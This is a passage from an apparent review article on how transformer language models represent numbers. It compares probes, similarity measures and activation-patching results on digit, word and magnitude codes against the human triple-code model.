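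A failed transfer also needs careful interpretation. Suppose the tag is (2, 0, 5) instead of (0, 0, 5). The digit probe then reads every word as two too large. The order and spacing are right, but R², the usual score for such a probe, is −2.2, which is worse than guessing the average every time. The correlation is still 1, so reporting it alongside R² would reveal the constant shift.

Changes in token position can also make a probe fail. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), frozen probes scored 21 to 29% on new numbered text in networks with random weights. Removing the numbering, which shifted the other tokens, lowered the scores to 11 to 12%. The paper warns that such a failure does not show that the information is missing. This matters for numbers because "forty-two" may take three tokens where "42" takes one.

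Codes can range from completely shared to completely separate. If the words were at (0.6n, 0.8n, 0), the digit probe would read them as 0.6, 1.2, 1.8 and 2.4, which is well above chance but wrong. Soto and Narasiwodeyar (2023), in *Improving the validity of neuroimaging decoding tests*, point out that successful transfer rules out only complete separation. They recommend also testing whether performance drops when the probe moves to the new format. When transfer beats chance, sharing is likely if there is no detectable drop, and the result is inconclusive if there is one.

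They checked this on the primary visual cortex, where earlier work had shown that the coding of position depends on orientation and vice versa. The transfer test alone wrongly gave strong evidence that the coding of position tolerates changes in orientation. Much of the risk in scans comes from pooling neurons into voxels, which doesn't happen with a transformer, but the reasoning for using two tests still applies.

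Transfer cannot distinguish a merged representation from a tagged one whose tag is at right angles to the number direction. A researcher can tell them apart by training another probe to identify the format. This probe performs at chance in the merged case and succeeds in the other two. In the toy model, the format probe and a number probe trained on digits together identify all three cases.

### Subspace overlap, Procrustes disparity and canonical correlation

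Three other measures compare the whole set of digit vectors with the whole set of word vectors. For subspace overlap, a researcher finds the k directions in which the digit vectors vary most, called principal components, and asks how much of the words' variance lies along them:

overlap = variance of the words along the digits' top k directions ÷ total variance of the words

In the toy model, the digits vary only along (1, 0, 0). The overlap is 1 in the merged and tagged cases, 0 in the separate case, and 0.36 in the in-between case, where the words are at (0.6n, 0.8n, 0). A constant tag has no effect because variance is measured around each format's average. If a researcher uses raw squared lengths without subtracting that average, the tagged case scores only 30/130, or 0.23, and looks mostly separate.

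The overlap also depends on k, because a random k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space captures k/d of the variance on average, and with k = d the overlap is always 1. The measure is also asymmetric, since words may lie entirely within the digits' subspace while digits use additional directions.

Procrustes disparity measures whether two sets of points have the same shape. The researcher shifts, rotates and uniformly scales one set to fit the other as closely as possible, and adds up the squared distances that remain:

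M² = min ‖sXR + t − Y‖²

Here X and Y hold the digit and word vectors, s is the scaling factor, R is the rotation, and t is a shift added to every vector. The disparity is 0 in all three toy cases because the merged points already coincide, a shift of (0, 0, 5) aligns the tagged ones, and a quarter turn aligns the separate ones. Low disparity therefore means that the two formats arrange the numbers alike, even if the arrangements lie in different parts of the space.

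The result depends on which adjustments the measure allows. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) defines a version that allows rotations and reflections but no shift. In the toy model, its square is still 0 for the merged and separate cases but about 43 for the tagged one, so it detects the tag but not the separation.

Disparity can also be insensitive to differences in shape. If the digits were evenly spaced and the words logarithmically spaced, as on Dehaene's number line, the disparity for 1 to 4 would be only 0.04, on a scale where 1 is the words' total variance. The two kinds of spacing differ little over just four small numbers.

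Canonical correlation analysis is more permissive still. It looks for one weighted sum of the digit dimensions and one of the word dimensions that rise and fall together as closely as possible:

ρ = max corr(Xv, Yw)

The maximum is over the weights v and w. Further pairs of weights, chosen so that their weighted sums are uncorrelated with the earlier ones, give further correlations, and researchers usually report the average. The toy model has only one correlation, which equals 1 in every case. With separate codes, for example, the weights (1, 0, 0) for digits and (0, 1, 0) for words both recover n.

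Canonical correlation analysis allows any invertible linear map, including one that stretches some directions more than others. Suppose digit vectors varied strongly with the number's size and weakly with whether it was odd or even, and word vectors did the reverse. The canonical correlations could still be perfect, but Procrustes disparity would reflect the difference. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) argue in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that a good measure should reflect it, because the directions of greatest variance tend to be similar across networks trained from different random starting points.

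None of the three measures can distinguish all the cases, but overlap and canonical correlation are useful together. Separate subspaces with matching contents would produce low overlap and high canonical correlation, and Hu and colleagues report this combination between different numerical tasks.

### Few numbers in many dimensions

The toy model has more numbers than dimensions. Real studies often have fewer, perhaps nine numbers in a residual stream with 4,000 dimensions. To fit any nine values with a weighted sum, a probe has to satisfy nine equations with 4,000 adjustable weights. This is nearly always possible, even when the nine vectors are random, so the probe has to be tested on numbers that were not in its training set.

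Canonical correlation fails in the same way. Kornblith and colleagues proved that when there are at least as many dimensions as data points, any measure that is unaffected by invertible linear maps gives the same score to every full-rank representation, meaning one whose vectors are linearly independent. A common variant, SVCCA, first reduces each set of vectors to its top principal components, but this helps only if there are far fewer components than numbers. For example, subtracting the average from the vectors for nine numbers leaves eight independent dimensions. If SVCCA keeps five components for each format, the two sets must share at least two dimensions, so at least two of the five correlations will be exactly 1, even for random vectors.

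Procrustes disparity is vulnerable for a different reason. Random points in a high-dimensional space are all nearly the same distance apart, so four random digit vectors and four random word vectors each form a nearly regular tetrahedron. Procrustes alignment can then fit one closely over the other even though the vectors are unrelated.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose a general remedy. The researcher shuffles the pairing, so that "3" might go with "seven", recomputes the score many times, and takes a high percentile of the shuffled scores as a threshold τ. The calibrated score measures how far the real score s exceeds it, as a share of the available room:

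calibrated score = max(0, (s − τ)/(s_max − τ))

The correction can change conclusions. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, similarity measured by Procrustes distance correlated at 0.89 with the language models' ability before calibration and at 0.39 after it. For a measure based on which items are near neighbours, the correlation stayed at about 0.85. Gröger and colleagues also warn against reporting only the best-matching layers, since the highest of many scores can be high by chance alone. Selecting the best-matching layers in each shuffle too corrects for this.

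Shuffling only works with enough numbers. Four numbers have only 24 possible pairings, and in the toy model two of them fit perfectly, the correct one and its exact reverse, because an evenly spaced line looks the same backwards. The smallest possible p-value is then 2/24, or 0.083, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05 however clear the structure is. Nine numbers have 362,880 pairings, which is enough. Using each number in dozens of sentences doesn't add pairings, because a fair shuffle has to move all the sentences about one number together.

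### Does the network use what a probe finds?

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, points out that even when a probe transfers perfectly, the information it reads may be left over from earlier processing and play no part in the answer. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a probe for true and false statements in Google's nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. The team used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, and ranked the features once by how closely they aligned with the probe and once by how strongly they affected the model's answer. Only about 12% of the top features appeared in both rankings. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped the model's answer on 13% of statements, compared with 6% for 16 features that ranked high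 only on alignment with the probe and 1% for random features.

How well a probe can read a number from a network's activations may not match how much those activations affect its answer. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count black shapes. In its final layers, probes could read the total from the image patches containing shapes with over 90% accuracy, but replacing those patches' activations did not change the answer. In the middle layers, probes did poorly on such patches, but copying the activations of one shape from a two-shape image to the same shape in a one-shape image changed the network's answer from 1 to 2.

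Geometry alone therefore doesn't settle how many codes a network has. Even with separate subspaces, an MLP unit that weights the stream by (1, 1, 0) responds identically to "3" and "three", much as Cohen Kadosh and Walsh argued for separate populations of neurons. Conversely, a network with a shared number direction might use the tag to send digits and words to different components.

Activation patching directly tests whether a model uses a representation, but the researcher has to choose what to copy. Replacing the vector for the word "one" with the whole vector for the digit 4 leaves an intact representation of 4 in all three cases, so a model that can compare numbers in either format will change its answer in each.

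Copying only the first entry is more revealing. In the tagged case, (1, 0, 5) becomes (4, 0, 5), the vector for "four", so a model asked to repeat the number should write "four" rather than "4". In the separate case, (0, 1, 0) becomes (4, 1, 0), which matches no number in either format. A component that reads the second entry still gets 1, and the unit with weights (1, 1, 0) gets 5. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024) uses patching to test whether a model that is translating represents a concept separately from the output language. It measures the probability of the words for each concept in each language, and the same could be done for "4" and "four".

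*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how patching part of a vector can wrongly suggest that a network stores information there. Suppose a network stores n as (n, 0, n) and computes its answer as twice the second entry plus the third. The first entry varies but has no effect on the answer, and the second has an effect but is normally zero. Replacing the n = 1 vector's component along the diagonal between these two entries with that of the n = 4 vector gives (2.5, 1.5, 1). The answer becomes 4, as if the network stored the number along that diagonal. One way to check is to remove the part of the direction that has no effect and patch again. Here that leaves only the second entry, which is zero in both vectors, so the answer stays at 1.

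| Test in the toy model | Merged | Tagged | Separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plot of digits and words | Formats coincide | Two parallel lines | Two lines at right angles |
| Probe for format | At chance | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Digit-trained probe, applied to words | Reads n | Reads n | Reads 0 |
| Probe trained on both formats | Reads n | Reads n | Reads n |
| Cosine between digit and word steps | 1 | 1 | 0 |
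| Subspace overlap | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Procrustes disparity, with shifts allowed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Canonical correlation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First entry of the digit 4 copied into "one" | The shared vector for 4 | The vector for "four" | A mixture that matches no number |

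## What is peculiar to numbers written in digits?

In the triple-code model, the Arabic-digit code represents 42 as a 4 followed by a 2. A transformer would have something comparable if part of its representation of 42 came from the written numeral rather than from the number's size. Similarity in written form often doesn't match similarity in size. For example, 199 and 200 are almost equal but have no digit in common, while 7 and 17 end in the same digit although one is more than twice the other.

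Researchers have found several kinds of structure in transformers that follow the numeral in this way. But most of them studied only numbers written in digits, and English number words also use base ten, so "forty-seven" ends in "seven" just as 47 ends in 7. A feature that groups 7, 17 and 47 might therefore reflect base ten in general rather than digits in particular.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They recorded GPT-J's residual stream after its first layer for the numbers 0 to 360 and applied a Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern down into regular waves. Strong waves appeared that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. Between 0 and 99, the direction in which the vectors varied most also rose almost in a straight line with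 the number. Kantamneni and Tegmark combined the two findings in one formula for the vector h of a number a:

h(a) = C · B(a)

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), …, cos(2πa/T₄), sin(2πa/T₄)], with periods T of 2, 5, 10 and 100

B(a) is a list of nine values, and C is a matrix, fitted to the model, that maps them to the thousands of entries of the residual stream. Each cosine-sine pair places the number a on a circle, with positions repeating every T numbers. Combining one circle with the linear term a gives a helix, like a spiral staircase on which 17 is directly above 7 when T = 10.

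| Coordinates | 7 | 17 | 42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 7 | 17 | 42 |
| Period 2 | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Period 5 | (−0.81, 0.59) | (−0.81, 0.59) | (−0.81, 0.59) |
| Period 10 | (−0.31, −0.95) | (−0.31, −0.95) | (0.31, 0.95) |
| Period 100 | (0.90, 0.43) | (0.48, 0.88) | (−0.88, 0.48) |

On the period-10 circle, each step from one number to the next is a turn of 36 degrees. The number 7 is at 252 degrees and 17 is at 612, which is the same point after one full turn. Numbers that end in the same digit always share a point on this circle. The number 42 is at 72 degrees, directly opposite 7 and 17. All three numbers leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, so they fall on the same point of the period-5 circle. Only the straight line and the period-100 circle separate 7 from 17.

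Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether the models use this structure by patching in the vector that the formula gives for a number and measuring how much the model's score for the correct sum rose. In GPT-J, patching in the real activations raised the score by 8.34 at the best layer, compared with 7.21 for the nine-value helix and 6.13 for nine principal components. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect. For some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, the helix did worse than the principal components (5.16 against 6.65), so the vectors must also contain something that the formula leaves out.

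*Manifold Pretraining Engineering* (Hong, Ma and Zhao, 2026) imposed a helix on small models during training by adding a penalty that grew as a model's vectors for numbers departed from the helix. In a model with 53 million parameters, this raised accuracy on new addition problems, averaged over training, from 18% to 70%. A helix with the numbers in shuffled positions made learning worse, so the benefit came from the arrangement rather than from the penalty itself. The correctly ordered helix hurt multiplication, so it seems to suit addition but not arithmetic in general.

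### Digit by digit

In earlier work, *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) examined the mistakes Llama 3 8B made on 5,000 sums of seven numbers each. Most of the wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. Across sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the errors involved a single digit, often not the last one. If the right answer was 833, the model was more likely to write 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. Noise in an approximate magnitude should instead make close answers like 831 and 834 more likely.

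Levy and Geva also had the model choose the larger of two numbers that differed in only one digit. It was right 94% of the time when the units differed, 97% when the tens did and 92% when the hundreds did. People with a magnitude code should find the task easiest when the hundreds differ, because those numbers are furthest apart.

To look for digits inside the model, they trained circular probes on 1,800 numbers and tested them on 200 others. For each digit position, a probe finds two directions in the activations that place the digits 0 to 9 around a circle, 36 degrees apart. Averaged over all but the earliest layers, the probes got every digit right for 91% of numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. Probes for digits in other bases were typically no more than 20% accurate. The base-10 result is more surprising for Llama 3, which receives 375 as one token, than for Mistral, which receives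 each digit separately.

A probe that placed all 2,000 numbers around a single circle was right less than 1% of the time. Levy and Geva suggested that the models may therefore store digits instead of a whole value. But placing numbers on that circle was a much harder test, since neighbouring numbers are only 0.18 degrees apart.

A probe's success with the tens digit also does not prove that the model has a separate feature for that digit. The probe could instead be reading the helix's period-100 circle, a smooth circle on which 49 and 50 are next to each other. The numbers 40 to 49 lie between 144 and 176 degrees on this circle. If the probe turns the circle back by about 16 degrees, all ten numbers are closer to 144 degrees, the position for the digit 4, than to the position for any other digit.

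To test whether Llama 3 uses the digit directions, Levy and Geva flipped one digit to the opposite side of its circle while the model completed sums such as "375 + 0 =". Flipping the tens digit of 375 should give 325. The model wrote exactly the intended number in 10 to 15% of cases, compared with about 0.1% by chance, and came close in about half. The digit directions clearly affect the answer, but the low rate of exact matches suggests that the model also represents the number in some other way, as Levy and Geva acknowledge.

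Better evidence that models process digits separately comes from Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*. They looked for MLP neurons whose activity depended on the calculation in one digit position, such as the 7 + 1 in 347 + 231. Then they replaced the activity of the units-digit group during that sum with its activity during 261 + 512. The first sum is 578 and the second is 773, so changing only the units digit should give 573. In Llama 3 8B, such replacements produced exactly the intended answer in 51% of additions for the units group, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds.

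The same experiment worked less often in the larger Llama 3 70B, between 15% and 34% of the time. Both models receive numbers up to 999 as single tokens, so this division doesn't come from the tokenizer. The groups are large, though, and together contain about 60% of the MLP units in an average layer of the 8B model. The main experiments also avoided sums that require carrying, where digit positions have to interact.

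A model's representation of the answer to a sum can also have digit structure. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) describes a circular layout for the hundreds digit of the result in Google's Gemma 2 2B. The layout becomes clearer in deeper layers.

### How common is this structure?

Levy and Geva failed to read whole values because of a limitation in their probe. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) used a probe that assigns each number from 0 to 999 a fixed pattern of sines and cosines. The waves together identify the number, much as the hands of a clock together give an exact time. The probe picks the number whose pattern best matches the embedding, so it can identify 42 even if the embedding of 42 was not in its training data.

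Kadlčík and colleagues tried this on the input embeddings of Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The probe was almost always right, and it beat linear, logarithmic and binary alternatives. It scored zero when they shuffled the embeddings. The exception was OLMo 2 32B, whose embeddings show little of the wave pattern, but it got only 0.05% of additions wrong. Wave-like embeddings are therefore common but not necessary for accurate addition, perhaps because a model can build a suitable representation in later layers.

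*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025), by much the same team, followed numbers beyond the embeddings, using ordinary text that included recipes, medical codes and legal dates. In six models, sine-wave probes were over 90% accurate at most layers. In Llama 3.2 1B, a probe trained on one middle layer also worked well on the others. Probes trained on ordinary text also worked on arithmetic prompts, but those trained on arithmetic prompts did badly on ordinary text. Much of the earlier work, including the helix study, used only arithmetic prompts or bare numbers.

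Štefánik and colleagues also examined numbers too long for one token. They could recover the second-to-last group of digits from the vector at the last token 99% of the time. The model had therefore recombined at least part of the split numeral, although accuracy fell quickly for numbers longer than three tokens.

Periodic patterns alone are weak evidence that a network has learned anything about digits. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined that was trained on ordinary text, including simple word embeddings. The peaks also appeared in a simple count of how often each number occurs in text, because people write round numbers more often than others.

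A peak at period 10 shows that numbers with different last digits have different average vectors. For a network to read the last digit easily, the ten groups of vectors must also be separate from one another. Fu and colleagues illustrate the difference with an embedding that is just one value:

e(n) = A × (last digit of n) + B × (the rest of n)

Each number's position is A times its last digit plus B times the number formed by the remaining digits, which is 1 for 17 and 0 for 7. If A is 5 and B is 0.03, then 7 is at 35, 17 is at 35.03 and 21 is at 5.06, so numbers with the same last digit sit together. If B is 31, 7 is still at 35, but 17 moves to 66, next to 21 at 67. The period-10 peak is as high as before, but a linear probe now identifies the last digit only about 11% of the time, barely better than guessing.

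Fu and colleagues found the same thing in real networks. They trained several on the same 10 billion tokens of web text and scored linear probes for the last digit on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. The probe scored 85 on a transformer but stayed at chance on an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, although the LSTM's period-10 wave was stronger. In eight existing models, from the small GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion parameters, probes for the remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10 all scored above 98.

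To find out where the usable last-digit feature comes from, they altered the training text or restricted what the transformer could see of it:

| Training condition | Last-digit score |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 85.4 |
| No more than eight numbers can interact | 77.2 |
| Numbers cannot interact with one another | 45.0 |
| Numbers swapped for those of other documents | 28.8 |
| Each number replaced at random, with overall frequencies kept | Chance |

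The period-10 peak remained after all of these changes. The drop to 28.8 shows that the model learns much of the last-digit feature from the words that occur with each number. For example, numbers ending in 9 might appear in prices and numbers ending in 0 in rough estimates. The model also learns the feature from other numbers nearby. Neither source requires numbers to be written in digits, because "seventeen" also occurs with particular words and other numbers.

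Models trained only on addition can also develop periodic features, with periods that depend on the base. Fu and colleagues could read remainders for 2, 5 and 10 in base 10, and for 3, 5 and 15 in base 15, but found no usable remainders in base 16. They attribute this to 16, unlike 10 and 15, not being a product of smaller numbers with no common divisor greater than 1. The quantities were of the same kind in each base, so these features come from how the numbers were written.

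Some remainders are not visible in the written number. Neither "42" nor "forty-two" shows the remainder after division by 7, and most of the models that Fu and colleagues tested were near chance at it, but DeepSeek-V3 scored 84. So the embeddings of at least one large model contain arithmetical properties that are not visible in the numeral.

### Similar as strings or as quantities?

A numeral such as 911 can be a quantity or simply a string of characters, as in a phone number. Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, asked six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to rate the similarity of two numbers from 0 to 1. They covered every pair from 0 to 999 and tried to predict the ratings from two distances. Edit distance is the smallest number of characters that one must insert, delete or replace to turn one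 string into the other. Numerical distance depends on the ratio of the two numbers:

d = 1 − exp(−|log x − log y|) = 1 − (smaller number ÷ larger number)

The edit distance between 100 and 200 is 1, while the edit distance between 199 and 200 is 3. The numerical distance, as a fraction of the larger number, is 0.5 for the first pair and 0.005 for the second.

In some versions of the prompt, Marjieh and colleagues wrote each number inside int() or str(), which programmers use to mark a value as a whole number or as text. The table gives the share of the variation in the ratings that each distance explained, averaged over the six models.

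| Prompt | Numerical distance alone | Edit distance alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain number | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.73 |
| int() | 0.65 | 0.16 | 0.72 |
| str() | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.62 |

The labels shifted the balance between numerical distance and edit distance in the expected direction. However, numerical distance still explained more than edit distance under str(), and edit distance still added a little to the prediction under int().

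The written form mattered more in less familiar notation. For Llama 3.1 70B, numerical distance explained 78% of the variation in base 10 and edit distance explained 11%. In base 4, numerical distance explained 34% and edit distance 37%.

"Similar" is ambiguous, and a person might also call 100 and 200 similar because they look alike. The ratings could therefore reflect how the models interpreted the question rather than how they represent numbers. Two further experiments address this. In Llama 3.1 8B, Marjieh and colleagues trained one linear probe to predict numerical distance and another to predict edit distance. The first probe's output correlated with its target at 0.92, and the second's at 0.65, so the model's activations carry information about both distances. The edit-distance probe's output also correlated with numerical distance at 0.53, although some overlap is unavoidable because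 numerals of different lengths tend to differ in both ways.

The other experiment had a correct answer. The task called for a compound at 785 parts per million, and the model had to choose between test tubes at 685 and 791. The number 685 looks more like the target, but 791 is far closer in value. Llama 3.1 8B chose the lookalike in 37% of such problems with three-digit numbers and 47% with five-digit numbers. GPT-4o did so in only 0.02% and 0.41%, even though edit distance had explained a good deal of its similarity ratings. Evidently, a model can hold information about the string that doesn't interfere with its answers when the task is clear.

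The same confusion affects embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector so that a program can search for similar texts. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) compares how similar these vectors are with how close the numbers they represent are. Even in recent large models, the similarity between vectors tracks how much the strings overlap more than how close the numbers are.

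### The step from 9 to 10

If a model represented only the size of numbers, the step from 9 to 10 would not stand out. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026) tested this in six models by placing the numbers 4 to 20 in ordinary sentences and measuring the distances between their vectors. It compared two predictions of these distances, one based on the difference between the numbers' logarithms and another that added a fixed amount whenever one number had a single digit and the other had two.

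The prediction with the extra step fitted better in all six models, at every layer Cacioli counted as primary. Its correlation with the measured distances was higher by a modest 0.02 to 0.09. Around 100, where numerals go from two digits to three, the improvement was 0.16 to 0.48. An artificial boundary around 150, where the number of digits stays the same, made little difference. In Llama 3 8B, it improved the correlation by 0.02, compared with 0.32 around 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark had also noticed a sharp break at 100 in GPT-J.

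In most of these models, 10 takes more tokens than 9. This could explain the step in those models but not in Llama 3, which shows the step even though it has a single token for each number. Cacioli concludes that the change in the number of characters and in the form of the numeral is enough to produce the step. But Llama 3 never receives the characters of 10, so it must have learned the difference from the contexts in which people write one-digit and two-digit numbers.

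The number of digits is still a minor part of the representation. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) reports that it accounts for 8 to 15% of the variation in distances between number vectors, compared with 55 to 63% for the logarithm of the number.

### Digits or base ten?

The last-digit feature is the best documented of these properties, but it is a poor candidate for a code specific to Arabic digits. From "twenty-one" onwards, English usually names the ones digit in a separate word, so a model could use the same period-10 circle for "forty-seven" and 47. It could also represent odd and even the same way in both formats, although Dehaene assigns parity to the digit code in people. Levy and Geva tested their digit-trained probes on number words, with partial success.

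Features for the tens and hundreds could also work for number words, since "forty" specifies the tens digit as clearly as the 4 does. But the 0 in the tens place of 407 has no matching word in "four hundred and seven". If a model had a feature for an empty tens place that worked for digits but not for words, that would be evidence of a digit code.

Edit distance is much more specific to digits. The numerals 12 and 13 share a 1, but nothing in "twelve" and "thirteen" corresponds to it. The step at 10 is also a good candidate for an effect specific to digits, because "nine" and "ten" are both short single words. The larger step at 100 is less informative because the wording also changes there, from "ninety-nine" to "one hundred".

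Neither Marjieh and colleagues nor Cacioli repeated these tests with number words. If the similarity of "twelve" and "thirteen" also followed the edit distance between 12 and 13, the model would be converting words into something like digits and using the digit code for both formats. The helix, the digit-position groups and the last-digit scores also come from experiments with digits alone. Štefánik and colleagues did include the words "one" to "ten", but they trained a new probe on them, so the result doesn't show whether words and digits share a pattern.

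## Do transformers represent magnitude regardless of format?

In the triple-code model, "42", "forty-two" and 42 dots all map to the same position on an internal number line. To have a comparable magnitude code, a transformer would have to order its representations of numbers by size and give each number the same position in every format. It would also have to place larger numbers closer together, so that 100 and 110 are closer than 10 and 20.

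Researchers have good evidence for the first two properties, but most of it comes from numbers written in digits, and a digit code could produce both properties. The length of a numeral grows with the logarithm of the number, so 10, 100 and 1,000 have two, three and four digits. A network that registered only that length would have a crude logarithmic number line. Only the third property separates a magnitude code from a digit code, and researchers have tested it least.

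### Distance, size and ratio effects

Shah, Marupudi and colleagues (2023), in *Numeric Magnitude Comparison Effects in Large Language Models*, looked for the effects that psychologists treat as signs of a number line in people. They ran the numbers 1 to 9 through six language models, including BERT and GPT-2, each with 110 to 140 million parameters. They wrote the numbers as digits, lowercase words and capitalised words, each a single token. Since a transformer has no response times, they used the similarity of two numbers' vectors (the cosine of the angle between them) instead, and assumed that numbers with more similar vectors are harder to tell apart.

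On this assumption, similarity should fall as two numbers get further apart (the distance effect) and rise with the smaller number of the pair (the size effect). It should also fall nonlinearly as the ratio of the larger number to the smaller one grows (the ratio effect). The table shows how well each prediction fitted, measured by R² averaged over models and layers.

| Effect | Digits | Lowercase words | Capitalised words |
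|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.965 | 0.941 | 0.946 |
| Size | 0.842 | 0.596 | 0.519 |
| Ratio | 0.808 | 0.779 | 0.793 |

Shah and colleagues concluded that the models show human-like distance and ratio effects in every format, but a strong size effect only for digits.

The first two rows are weak evidence of compression. To measure the size effect, the researchers averaged each number's similarity to all the larger numbers up to 9. The number 1 has eight larger partners, which are 4.5 away on average, while 8 has only 9, which is 1 away, so evenly spaced numbers would also produce a perfect size effect. The distance effect barely distinguishes compressed from even spacing. When similarities are averaged over all pairs at each distance, a straight line would fit logarithmically spaced numbers with an R² of 0.99 and evenly spaced ones with an R² of 1.

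In a more direct test, the researchers placed the nine numbers along a line so that the gaps matched the similarities as closely as possible. The positions correlated with the numbers' logarithms at only 0.56 on average. Evenly spaced numbers would have correlated at about 0.95, so the low correlation came mainly from irregular placement rather than a lack of compression. In GPT-2, for example, 2 was much too far from 1, and 9 was very far from 8.

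Using similarity in place of response time is also questionable. Two vectors with hundreds of entries can be alike overall and still differ clearly in the one direction that a comparison depends on. The researchers measured similarity only within each format, never between "3" and "three", so the results would fit three separate number lines as well as a single shared one.

Hu and colleagues later put the numbers 1 to 9 in sentences and again found strong distance and ratio effects for digits, both in BERT and in the much larger Qwen2.5-Math. The larger model showed the size effect in sentences like "A number bigger than two is three" but not in the matching sentences about smaller numbers.

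### Logarithmic or linear?

Two later studies of larger models seem to contradict each other. Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, gave Llama 2 and Mistral models 9,000 addition problems with numbers of 2 to 10 digits, and trained linear probes to read those numbers from the residual stream. The probes' predictions correlated very highly with the true values. A probe with an extra nonlinear layer did no better, so the researchers call the encoding linear. But at every layer of the models, fewer than half of the predictions were within 1% of the right number.

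The dataset had equally many problems for each number of digits, so a probe that detected only the number of digits would already score an R² of about 0.99 on a logarithmic scale. In the first layer of Llama 2 7B, the probes gave similar predictions for all numbers of the same length. By layer 10, the predictions were much closer to the true values. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model first estimates a number from its length and then refines the estimate.

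AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, argued instead that the spacing is compressed. They had six models repeat numbers in prompts of the form "a=a, b=b, x=" and recorded the activations at the last equals sign. The numbers came from groups around successive powers of ten. The researchers then found the single direction in which the vectors varied most, and checked whether the numbers were in order along it and how the gaps between groups changed:

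gap between group i and the next = α · βⁱ

If the spacing were linear, each gap would be ten times the one before, so β would be 10. Logarithmic spacing makes all the gaps equal, so β is 1. A β of 0.5 means that each gap is half the previous one, a stronger compression than logarithmic. As a control, the researchers repeated the experiment with random strings of letters matched to the numbers in length. In the table, an order score of 1 is perfect.

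| Model | Order of numbers | Order of letter strings | β for numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.97 | 0.45 | 0.83 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.95 | 0.11 | 0.58 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.96 | 0.89 | 1.05 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.41 | 0.56 | 1.14 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.93 | 0.57 | 1.33 |

Spacing was much closer to logarithmic than to even in every model, although in Llama 3.1 8B the numbers were too poorly ordered for β to be very informative. In Pythia and Mistral, meaningless letter strings were almost as well ordered as numbers, so string length could explain much of the result. String length can't explain the result in GPT-2, where the letter strings were hardly ordered.

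The two studies' findings conflict less than their titles suggest. "Linear" describes how a probe reads the value, and "logarithmic" describes how the values are spaced. Zhu and colleagues trained their probes to predict log₂ n rather than n because the numbers covered a wide range. If a model placed 1, 2, 4 and 8 at positions 0, 1, 2 and 3, the spacing would be logarithmic, and a linear probe could predict log₂ n perfectly.

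Some of the remaining disagreement comes from the choice of direction. When AlQuabeh and colleagues used a supervised method, which finds the direction that best predicts the numbers themselves, β ranged from 1.15 to 14.87. A residual stream with thousands of dimensions can have several directions that increase with a number at different rates, and a supervised method selects the one that best fits its target. Logarithmic spacing therefore describes the direction of greatest variation in these models, but it may not be the only scale they contain.

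The similarity ratings that Marjieh and colleagues collected also support compression. Edit distance combined with the ratio-based distance explained 73% of the variation in the ratings, while edit distance combined with the plain difference between the numbers explained 57%.

### Does Weber's law hold in a transformer?

Under Weber's law, the smallest difference people can detect is a constant proportion of the quantity. Someone who can barely tell 10 from 12 should barely be able to tell 100 from 120. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* applied this idea to models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The study put each of 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000, all written in digits, in five sentences, averaged the vectors for each number, and measured the distance between every pair of averages.

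In Llama 3 8B, differences between the numbers' logarithms explained 83 to 88% of the variation in these distances at the best layers, compared with 14 to 32% for differences between the numbers themselves. Logarithmic spacing also fitted better at all 16 later layers tested in both Llama and Mistral, and in a Qwen model added afterwards. Token count can't explain this in Llama 3, because 25 of the 26 numbers are single tokens.

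The study reconciles the earlier findings by arguing, correctly, that logarithmic spacing is smooth enough for linear probes to work. But the findings conflicted less than the study suggests, because Zhu and colleagues used logarithmic targets throughout. The study wrongly reports that they found linear targets suited their probes better than logarithmic ones.

The logarithmic pattern is clearest over a wide range of numbers. When Cacioli used only numbers between 70 and 130, where the step at 100 dominates, the correlation between the measured distances and the differences between the numbers' logarithms was at most 0.44 in each of the six models.

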